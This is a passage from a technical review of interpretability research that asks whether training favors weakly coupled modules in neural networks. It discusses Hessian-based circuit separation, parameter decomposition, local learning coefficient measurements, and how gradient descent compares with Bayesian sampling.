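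On TinyStories-1M, a model with one million parameters, the local basis gave consistently sparser interactions than PCA. The researchers computed its second rotation from 50,000 text sequences, compared with 500 for GPT-2 small, so the extra data may have helped. They did not try more data on the larger model. They wrote that even if the share of removable edges rose from 80% to 90%, a detailed search for modules would still not be possible.

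They speculate that they got this result because the method assumes too few features. A basis can't contain more features than the layer has dimensions, so it can't describe a network in superposition. This would fit with the basis doing better on the toy networks. We therefore can't tell from this result whether language models have weakly coupled parts, because a network with many overlapping modules and a network with none could both look dense in this basis. They planned to generalize the method to more features than dimensions.

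### Separating circuits with the Hessian

Searching in parameter space avoids having to choose features for each layer. In 2023, Dmitry Vaintrob and Nina Rimsky tried this on an image classifier that could solve its task in two ways. They made each training image by averaging the pixels of a handwritten digit and a random black-and-white pattern with the same label, so either one was enough to determine the answer. A convolutional network trained only on these mixed images reached about 95% accuracy. It also got more than 50% right on pure digits and on pure patterns, so it had learned both methods.

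They then computed the Hessian of the loss on each pure dataset. Its eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues are the parameter changes that damage performance fastest. If the digit circuit and the pattern circuit use different parameters, the leading eigenvectors for digits should be linearly independent of those for patterns. Vaintrob and Rimsky found that they were, at least among the top eigenvectors.

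This allowed them to damage one circuit and leave the other nearly intact. To damage the pattern circuit, take a leading eigenvector v for patterns and collect the leading eigenvectors for digits as the rows of a matrix V. Then move the parameters by

Δθ = t · (I − VᵀV) · v

where t sets the size of the step. The matrix in brackets removes the part of v that would affect digits. Moving along this direction raised the loss on patterns while the loss on digits stayed low, and swapping the two datasets reversed the result.

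The experiment favored separation because the task had two complete solutions by design and because, for these tests, the network had extra training on the pure datasets, which added pressure to keep both circuits working on their own. Based on quick checks, Vaintrob and Rimsky thought that a network without this extra training behaved similarly. They left the details of their independence tests to a later write-up.

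The method also needs the pure datasets. Vaintrob and Rimsky found that simply sorting the eigenvectors of the mixed loss does not separate the circuits. The redundant modules from the discussion of the sum rule show one way this can happen. If each circuit contributes one weight and the mixed output is (a + b)x, the steep direction raises a and b together, so it does not distinguish the two circuits. On a dataset that uses only the first circuit, the steep direction is a alone, which identifies that circuit's weight.

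For cases without pure data, they trained a second system to push a network's parameters away from the solution along selected Hessian directions until one circuit broke. In a modular addition network, all the circuits still worked after a displacement of 10 units, but one broke at 15. They did not expect this version to work well on large models. The computation needed to find Hessian eigenvectors also grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters, so they suggested studying large models one subsystem at a time.

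### Splitting the parameters

Several of the researchers behind the interaction basis later worked on *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun et al., 2025), which treats each mechanism of a network as a vector with one entry per network parameter. These vectors sum to the network's full parameter vector. A mechanism can span many neurons and overlap with others in superposition, which the interaction basis could not represent.

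Their method used gradients to estimate how much each vector mattered on an input, and such estimates are often poor. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) replaced them with direct tests: remove random amounts of the supposedly unneeded parts and check whether the output changes. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) made the test harder by choosing the removals that do the most damage.

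In the 2026 version, each weight matrix is a sum of subcomponents, and each subcomponent is the outer product of two vectors. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns. A small neural network estimates each subcomponent's importance on each input, as a number from 0 to 1. The method scales a subcomponent of importance g by any factor between g and 1, and the output should stay nearly the same. So a subcomponent of importance 1 must stay unchanged, while one of importance 0 can be partly or completely removed. Training also penalizes importance, so that each input uses few subcomponents, and penalizes subcomponents that are important on many inputs.

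Every allowed combination of removals must preserve the output, not just removing the subcomponents one at a time or all together. If two subcomponents cancel each other, for example, removing both changes nothing but removing one does, so the method has to count both as important. On a given input, the unneeded subcomponents are therefore free directions that do not interact, at least over the range from full strength to zero. However, the argument about free directions concerns modules that exchange few variables, whereas this method looks for parts that the network needs on few inputs. A part that is rarely needed could still depend on many others when it is needed.

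Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, about 28 million of which lie outside the tables that convert between words and vectors. They split its 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 of these were ever meaningfully important, and each position in a text used 205 on average. The next table compares the model's loss on held-out text after different removals. The last column gives the share of the original training that would have produced a model with the same loss.

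| Subcomponents kept | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random partial removal of unneeded ones | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

A loss increase of 0.13 therefore corresponds to nearly three quarters of the training. The only comparable figure Bushnaq and colleagues know of is 10%, for a method that replaced a single layer of GPT-4.

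The decomposition did worst on the harshest test, in which an optimizer searched for the most damaging allowed removals. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. Removing certain combinations of subcomponents that the method labels unneeded can therefore still destroy the output. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a good decomposition need not survive every such attack, but they acknowledge that theirs is not robust to 160 steps or more.

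Many subcomponents were nevertheless easy to interpret. In attention layers they often spanned several heads, and some combined to perform recognizable functions, such as moving information from the previous word. With the same number of active parts, the decomposition lost less performance than transcoders, which are sparse models trained to imitate a layer's output. This advantage disappeared when the researchers trained both methods on matching objectives, although the transcoders were more prone to overfit their training objective.

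Bushnaq and colleagues also developed a way to cluster subcomponents into larger components, but they seldom used it because single subcomponents were usually interpretable on their own. Most of the parts they analyze are therefore pieces of individual weight matrices, much smaller than the modules in the argument about free directions.

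## Whether training favors weakly coupled solutions

The searches above found fairly clear modules in one small network, which the researchers had picked for its clarity, and none in GPT-2 small. The search methods may be at fault, but it is also possible that training does not favor weakly coupled parts. The claim that it does combines three statements:

- A weakly coupled solution has a lower λ than a strongly coupled solution to the same task.
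- The task has a weakly coupled solution whose loss is equally low.
- Training tends to choose the solution with the lower λ.

Each of these could be false even if the other two are true.

### Measurements of λ

Searches of arXiv turn up no experiment that measures the LLC of both a modular and a non-modular solution to the same task. In the calculations with adjustable cross weights, coupling left λ unchanged in the linear networks and raised it in some of the networks with tanh or ReLU links.

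*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) derives exact LLC formulas for competing solutions to one task, addition modulo a prime p. Each hidden unit squares its input and has 3p weights, 2p incoming and p outgoing, which can be rescaled in one way without changing the unit's output. For a typical solution in a network with K hidden units that is not too wide, the LLC is λ = K(3p − 1)/2, which is 100 for ten units and p = 7. This formula depends on how many units a solution uses and not on which weights are zero, so arranging the same units into modules does not lower the LLC it gives. A modular solution has many weights at exactly zero, however, so it may be one of the special cases that the formula excludes.

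Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, measured the LLC of single attention heads throughout the training of a two-layer transformer. For each measurement, they let one head's weights vary and froze the rest of the network. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* had already divided the training of this kind of network into stages. The network first learns pairs of adjacent words, then longer phrases. It then develops heads that attend to the previous word, followed by induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict the word that followed it.

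The heads had similar LLCs early in training, but their LLCs diverged as they took on different jobs. By the end of training, second-layer heads that followed a simple rule, such as induction, had lower LLCs than heads that had memorized many phrases. The LLC also depended on the data. The two induction heads had almost the same LLC on general text, but one had a much higher LLC on code, and removing that head did the most harm on text with punctuation and special characters. Wang and colleagues trust the order of their estimates more than the values, because nobody knows the true LLC of a transformer.

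The estimates have a more basic problem at larger scale. Ji, Wang and Sun, in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, found that the usual noisy-step method moves each weight of Pythia-1B by several times its typical size, which changes the model's predictions. When they held the sampler close enough to preserve the predictions, the result reflected little except that constraint. They instead computed the curvature of the loss for each of the model's 144 components (attention heads and fully connected blocks). The LLC estimate based on these curvatures did not settle at any value. Over the highest range they tested, making the cutoff a hundred times stricter raised the estimate about sixteenfold, because the curvatures range from large to small with no gap. A comparison of two solutions by λ at this scale would therefore have to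 specify the cutoff.

### Why the LLCs of components do not measure coupling

Ji and colleagues also estimated λ for eight heads in the model's first layer together, and the result was 5.8% lower than the sum of the eight separate estimates. They prove that, for a quadratic loss, the joint estimate cannot exceed the sum, and that coupling makes it strictly lower. This seems to contradict the claim that coupling raises λ.

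Measuring each module with the other frozen does not test whether training favors weakly coupled solutions, because the frozen measurements already include the effect of coupling. In the earlier network with y₁ = b·a·x₁ and y₂ = d·w·a·x₁, these measurements give λ₁,C and λ₂, which add to 3/2. The joint λ is 1 because d can compensate for a change in a. The gap between the sum and the joint λ therefore measures how far the modules can compensate for each other. Testing Bushnaq and colleagues' claim requires comparing the network with one that does the same task with less coupling.

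When the loss is not quadratic, the joint λ can also be higher than the sum of the components' separate values. Ji and colleagues give the example of two components that back each other up and together output a + b − ab, with a = b = 1. Setting either one to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero makes it 0. Near the reference the loss is u²v², where u and v are the changes in a and b. Each component alone has λ = 0, but together they have λ = 1/2. The two free directions interact, and measuring one component at a time misses this.

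To look for such effects in Pythia-1B, they computed higher-order terms of the loss involving two components and checked whether these terms rose and fell during training along with the extra damage from removing both components. The correlation was 0.14 to 0.16 for 43 pairs in a bracket-matching circuit and 0.05 for 43 control pairs. Such interactions therefore exist in a trained language model, but the measurement does not show whether a less coupled model would have a lower λ.

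Work on susceptibilities comes closest to measuring relations between components with the Bayesian posterior. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) measures how the loss from varying one component's weights responds when the data shift slightly, and describes this as a rate of change of the LLC. Repeating the measurement for many pieces of text gives each component a profile of the data it responds to. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the profiles of 32 components. Replacing the posterior with plain Gaussian noise on the weights made the profiles more alike, so the shape of the loss helps distinguish components.

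However, components can have similar profiles without being coupled. Two unconnected modules that label photographs side by side would have similar profiles if difficult photographs always came in pairs. Each measurement also varies only one component at a time, so it cannot detect when moving along a free direction in one component removes a free direction in another.

### Whether a weakly coupled solution exists at low loss

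Bushnaq and colleagues concede that non-modular solutions may be more numerous or simply better, and experiments with evolved networks partly support this. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2012) used a modular task in which a small network had to combine answers about the left and right halves of its input. Many non-modular networks performed well. Clune and colleagues also state that the best non-modular design usually outperforms the best modular one, although a bias toward modular designs can make adaptation faster and eventually more successful.

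The total volume of each kind of solution depends on the number of solutions as well as their λ. If a task has a million separate non-modular solutions for every modular one, all with equal loss, the non-modular solutions have an advantage of log(1,000,000), or 13.8, in log-volume. A modular solution whose λ is lower by 2 gains 2·log n, so it overtakes them at about n = 1,000, apart from constant terms. But nobody has counted either kind of solution in a real network. The number of solutions could also grow exponentially with network size, and the log-volume advantage would then grow in proportion to that size.

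The evidence from networks trained by gradient descent varies by task. When Golechha and colleagues rewarded separation during training, a small transformer still learned modular addition perfectly, but a separated version of Gemma performed worse than the ordinary model.

### The shared stream of a transformer

The argument about modules assumes that one module reads a few variables of another. In a transformer, components communicate through the residual stream, so each component reads the sum of everything that earlier layers wrote. Pythia-1B has 16 layers with nine components each, which gives 9,720 pairs in which one component can read directly from another. No weight belongs to a single pair, so we cannot cut one connection by setting its weight to zero. Two components are separate only if the later one reads none of the directions that the earlier one writes to.

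Transformers also divide the residual stream by a measure of its overall size before each layer reads it. A component that writes a large output in any direction therefore shrinks the signal that later components read from all the other components.

Within a narrow task, the interface can still be small. The bracket-matching circuit in Pythia-1B tracks which brackets are open and predicts the next closing one. Ji and colleagues fitted four sets of directions, for the current symbol, the open brackets, the position and the answer, which together span 70 of the residual stream's 2,048 dimensions. When they deleted everything that 24 components wrote outside these 70 dimensions, the model kept about 76% of its preference for the correct bracket over a randomly chosen wrong one. Deleting the 24 open-bracket dimensions from the components that write them cut accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while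 deleting 24 random dimensions hardly changed it.

This result covers only strings of brackets, but a free direction of the whole network has to leave the output unchanged on all the training data. The same components also process ordinary text, so a mediating variable that never matters for brackets may matter elsewhere, for example for French verbs.

Superposition creates a further difficulty because feature directions cannot all be perpendicular. Two random directions in 2,048 dimensions have a typical overlap of 1/√2,048, or about 0.022, so a module that reads one feature also picks up about 2% of another, even if the second feature is irrelevant to its function. At a cutoff of ε = 10⁻⁴, the threshold for a link is 0.01, so each of these leaks counts as a link. Under the logarithmic rule, a leak adds log 2.2, or about 0.8, while an intended link of strength 1 adds 4.6. A thousand independent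 leaks would add about 790, far more than the intended link.

A network can reduce this interference by representing features that often occur together in directions with less overlap. Its units can also filter out small inputs, as in the error-suppressing link, where a small change in one module barely affects the other. Whether trained networks suppress interference well enough to keep modules weakly coupled is an empirical question.

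A network can have modules even if its neurons are mixed. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) defines three nested notions of modularity, one of which requires that some rotation of the activations reveal functionally independent subspaces. The paper tests candidate modules by removing them and checking which functions get worse. Separate perpendicular subspaces would also prevent leaks in the residual stream, but they leave less room for features. Golechha and colleagues found the same drawback when they split a layer into blocks.

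### Gradient descent is not Bayesian sampling

With enough data, a Bayesian learner favors the solution with the lowest λ among those that fit equally well. Murfet and Troiani use the term structural Bayesianism for the broader idea that the posterior can favor some algorithmic structures over others. Cullen and colleagues note that the Bayesian theory describes learning as the amount of data grows, whereas a training run usually has a fixed dataset and only the number of steps grows. They therefore treat which solution has the lower λ and when gradient descent moves to it as separate questions.

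The loss (w + 1)²(w − 1)⁴ from the beginning of the report shows how much gradient descent and Bayesian learning can differ. It has a minimum at −1 with λ = 1/2 and one at 1 with λ = 1/4, separated by a peak at w = −1/3. Plain gradient descent reaches 1 from 58% of the starting points between −2 and 2, and −1 from the other 42%. These shares need not follow λ, and training for longer does not change them. A Bayesian learner weights each minimum by the volume of low-loss parameters around it. The share of that volume near 1 is about 97% at a loss cutoff of 10⁻⁴ and 99.6% at 10⁻⁸, and it approaches 100% as data accumulate. Real training adds noise, which can carry the parameters over low barriers, but this does not make it a Bayesian sampler.

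Scherlis and Belrose, in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, compare gradient descent with Bayesian learning within a single minimum. If the loss is ½hθ², where h is the curvature, and gradient descent starts from points with a spread of 1, the spread shrinks to e^(−ht) after time t. At t = 2, it is 0.14 for a curvature of 1 and 0.0003 for a curvature of 4, a ratio of about 400. For a Bayesian learner with plenty of data, the spread is proportional to 1/√h, so the ratio is 2. Adding noise of equal strength in every direction to gradient descent would restore the Bayesian result, but the noise in stochastic gradient descent is stronger in steep directions.

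In this simple model, neither learner reduces the spread along exactly free directions, but the two differ on weak links. A fixed link of weight 0.1 that adds 0.01·(a − 1)² to the loss gives a curvature of 0.02, so gradient descent needs a time of about 50 to reduce the spread by a factor of e. With a link of weight 1, it needs a time of 0.5. Training time therefore acts as a kind of cutoff, but the spread shrinks exponentially with it, whereas the volume formula is a power law.

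Scherlis and Belrose think that training real networks probably doesn't sample from the Bayesian posterior. They endorse a weaker hypothesis, that the probability of ending in a low-loss region is proportional to the region's volume under the distribution of starting parameters, however training behaves within the region. As support, they cite work by Mingard and colleagues, who found that stochastic gradient descent behaves approximately like a Bayesian sampler. They also cite Chiang and colleagues, who drew random parameters until a network fit the training data. On very simple tasks, these networks generalized about as well as trained ones. The weaker hypothesis is enough for the argument about modules if modular regions have more volume.

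### Changing λ to change what a network learns

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) tested the link between λ and training directly, although the two solutions they compared do not differ in modularity. They trained transformers to judge whether a sequence of parentheses was correctly nested. They left out of the training data all sequences that had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but were not correctly nested. A network could reach perfect training accuracy either by checking the nesting or by comparing the two counts. Testing a network on the omitted sequences shows which rule it learned, since only a network that compares counts accepts them.

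Wang and Murfet measured how each training example affected the LLC of each solution and built new training sets from examples that should favor one solution. One set added sequences that are correctly nested except for an extra pair of closing parentheses at the end. These sequences raised the LLC of networks that check nesting and hardly changed the LLC of networks that compare counts. All 100 new networks trained on this set learned to compare counts. On the original data, most networks had learned to compare counts, but some had learned to check nesting.

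A second set was meant to raise the LLC of networks that compare counts. It lowered the LLC of both solutions, but lowered it more for networks that check nesting, so the difference still moved in the intended direction. Average accuracy on the omitted sequences rose from 0.31 to 0.50, which means that more networks checked nesting.

In both cases training moved toward the solution whose relative LLC had fallen. Wang and Murfet treat this as evidence that gradient descent follows the posterior, which they call a hypothesis rather than a theorem. But the added examples also changed the gradients. Near-misses that are easy to reject by counting may have made counting faster to learn. Training speed and λ would then predict the same outcome, so showing that λ is the cause would take an experiment where they predict different ones.

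Other work uses the posterior only to describe a network, so it does not need this hypothesis. For example, *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) treats the neighborhood of each point on the training path as a small Bayesian model. This is a legitimate way to measure that neighborhood, but it does not explain why training reached that point.

### Whether flatness predicts anything

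*Why I stopped being into basin broadness*, a forum post, argues against using the Hessian to predict how well a network generalizes. The Hessian combines the curvature of the loss with respect to the network's outputs and the Jacobian J, which describes how each output responds to each weight. (A further term, with second derivatives of the outputs, vanishes when the network fits perfectly.) The curvature with respect to the outputs gives no information about the weights, and for squared error it is a constant. The useful information is therefore in J, so the post recommends studying J directly, or the neural tangent kernel JJᵀ, which describes how a training step on one input changes the output on another.

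If the loss grows quadratically in every direction that leaves the set of minima, λ is half the rank of J, so this objection does not conflict with using λ.

A commenter on the post replied that second derivatives are the wrong measure for neural networks, whose minima are degenerate, and that singular learning theory gives the correct one. Their example was the loss w₁⁴w₂⁶, whose second derivatives all vanish at the origin. The product rule gives λ = 1/6. They also claimed that the theory's large-data behavior appears at around 200 data points, without saying for which models, and conceded that real training is not Bayesian. The reply therefore addresses the objection to the Hessian but not the doubt about gradient descent.

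### Measured volumes

If volume matters more than λ, we could compare the volumes of modular and non-modular solutions directly. Scherlis and Belrose's method starts at the trained parameters, picks random directions, and finds how far it can move in each before the KL divergence from the trained network exceeds a cutoff. It combines these distances into a volume, weighted by the initialization distribution. It samples flat directions more often to find larger volumes.

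Scherlis and Belrose estimate that, for Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million parameters, a random draw of starting parameters has about a one in 10^360,000,000 chance of landing within 0.01 of the trained model. This is about 39 bits per parameter, more than the 16 or 32 bits of ordinary storage formats. Either the estimated probability is much too low, or the trained weights lie far out in the tail of the starting distribution. Scherlis and Belrose say they do not know how close their estimates are to the truth.

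They also compared two image classifiers with 3.4 million parameters, one of which they had trained to do badly on a separate "poison" set. Both fit the training data, but the poisoning made one generalize worse. The poisoned network had the smaller volume at the end of training, as the volume hypothesis predicts, but the larger volume for much of the run. The order reversed at around 30,000 steps, when the losses on ordinary held-out images and on the poison set also diverged strongly from each other.

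These volumes can't yet be used to test the claim about modules. On a plot of log volume against the log of the cutoff ε, the estimates for Pythia had a slope of about N/2, where N is the number of parameters. Taken literally, this slope would mean that the network has no free directions. Scherlis and Belrose suspect that the KL divergence or the starting distribution is responsible. The sampling alone could also produce this slope, because a random direction in millions of dimensions almost always includes some movement along a curved direction. The distance to the cutoff then shrinks like √ε, and the estimated volume shrinks like ε^(N/2), however many free directions there are.

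The method also counts only points that it can reach in a straight line without the loss exceeding the cutoff. In the network that outputs a·b·x, the weights (1, 1) and (2, 1/2) give the same function. Halfway between them, at (1.5, 0.75), the loss (ab − 1)² is 0.016, so with a cutoff of 0.01, a search from (1, 1) excludes (2, 1/2). The method therefore misses most of a curved valley, such as the one that ReLU rescaling produces.

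Detecting the effect of weak links would also require very precise volume estimates. The logarithm of the estimated volume for Pythia 31M is about −830 million. The tanh link with weight 0.1 reduced the log volume by about 3 at a cutoff of 10⁻⁶, so a thousand such links would change the total by a few parts in a million.

### Other explanations of modularity

If trained networks do turn out to have weakly coupled parts, free directions would be only one possible explanation. Another is pressure to use few connections. Clune and colleagues evolved some networks for performance alone and others for both performance and few connections. Selecting for few connections made the networks more modular, even on tasks that were not modular. These networks also adapted faster. When the task changed from requiring a pattern on both sides of the input to requiring it on either side, they needed a median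 of 3 generations, compared with 65 for networks evolved for performance alone. For the reverse change, the medians were 12 and 222.5.

Standard training often includes weight decay, a kind of connection cost that penalizes the sum of squared weights. But this penalty is the same for one weight of 1 as for a hundred weights of 0.1, so it does not directly favor fewer connections. Clune and colleagues also evolved their networks by mutation and selection rather than training them by gradient descent.

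In 2005, Kashtan and Alon attributed modularity to changing goals, but the AI Safety Camp group failed to reproduce their experiment. Clune and colleagues found that adding changing goals to a connection cost raised modularity further. Changing goals are a less clear explanation for a network trained on a fixed dataset, because every batch is a random sample of the same mixture of tasks.

Noise inside a network may be another cause of weak coupling. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) obtains modular connections from a training penalty based on the noise of biological neurons, whose variability grows with their activity. One of its experiments bears on whether gradient descent uses modules when they are available. Networks that combined fully connected layers with separate blocks were trained to learn four independent functions,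 each of one variable. When the blocks had at least two layers, they alone learned the nonlinear functions, even if the fully connected layers were deeper. With shallower blocks, the fully connected layers learned part of these functions. Because the separate blocks were built into the networks, this experiment does not show that training would create them.

Another explanation is sample efficiency, the ability to learn from fewer examples. Suppose a task consists of two unrelated yes-or-no questions, each of which depends on its own ten yes-or-no inputs. A single table covering all twenty inputs has 1,048,576 rows, while two separate tables have 1,024 rows each. A learner that keeps the questions separate can fill both tables from a small fraction of the possible inputs. For a Bayesian learner, this explanation largely agrees with the one based on free directions, because the expected error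 on new data after n examples is about λ/n, so a solution that needs fewer examples has a lower λ.

Gradient descent may not favor weakly coupled solutions early in training. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) compares two versions of a simple model that learns 1,000 skills of different frequency. In the modular version, each skill has its own parameter. In the non-modular version, every skill is spread over all the parameters. The non-modular version had lower loss at first because most of its resources went to the frequent skills. The modular version learned all skills at a similar pace and did better later, provided the number of parameters was not too large. Because each version's structure was fixed, the comparison does not show whether a network that starts with a non-modular solution would later switch to a modular one.
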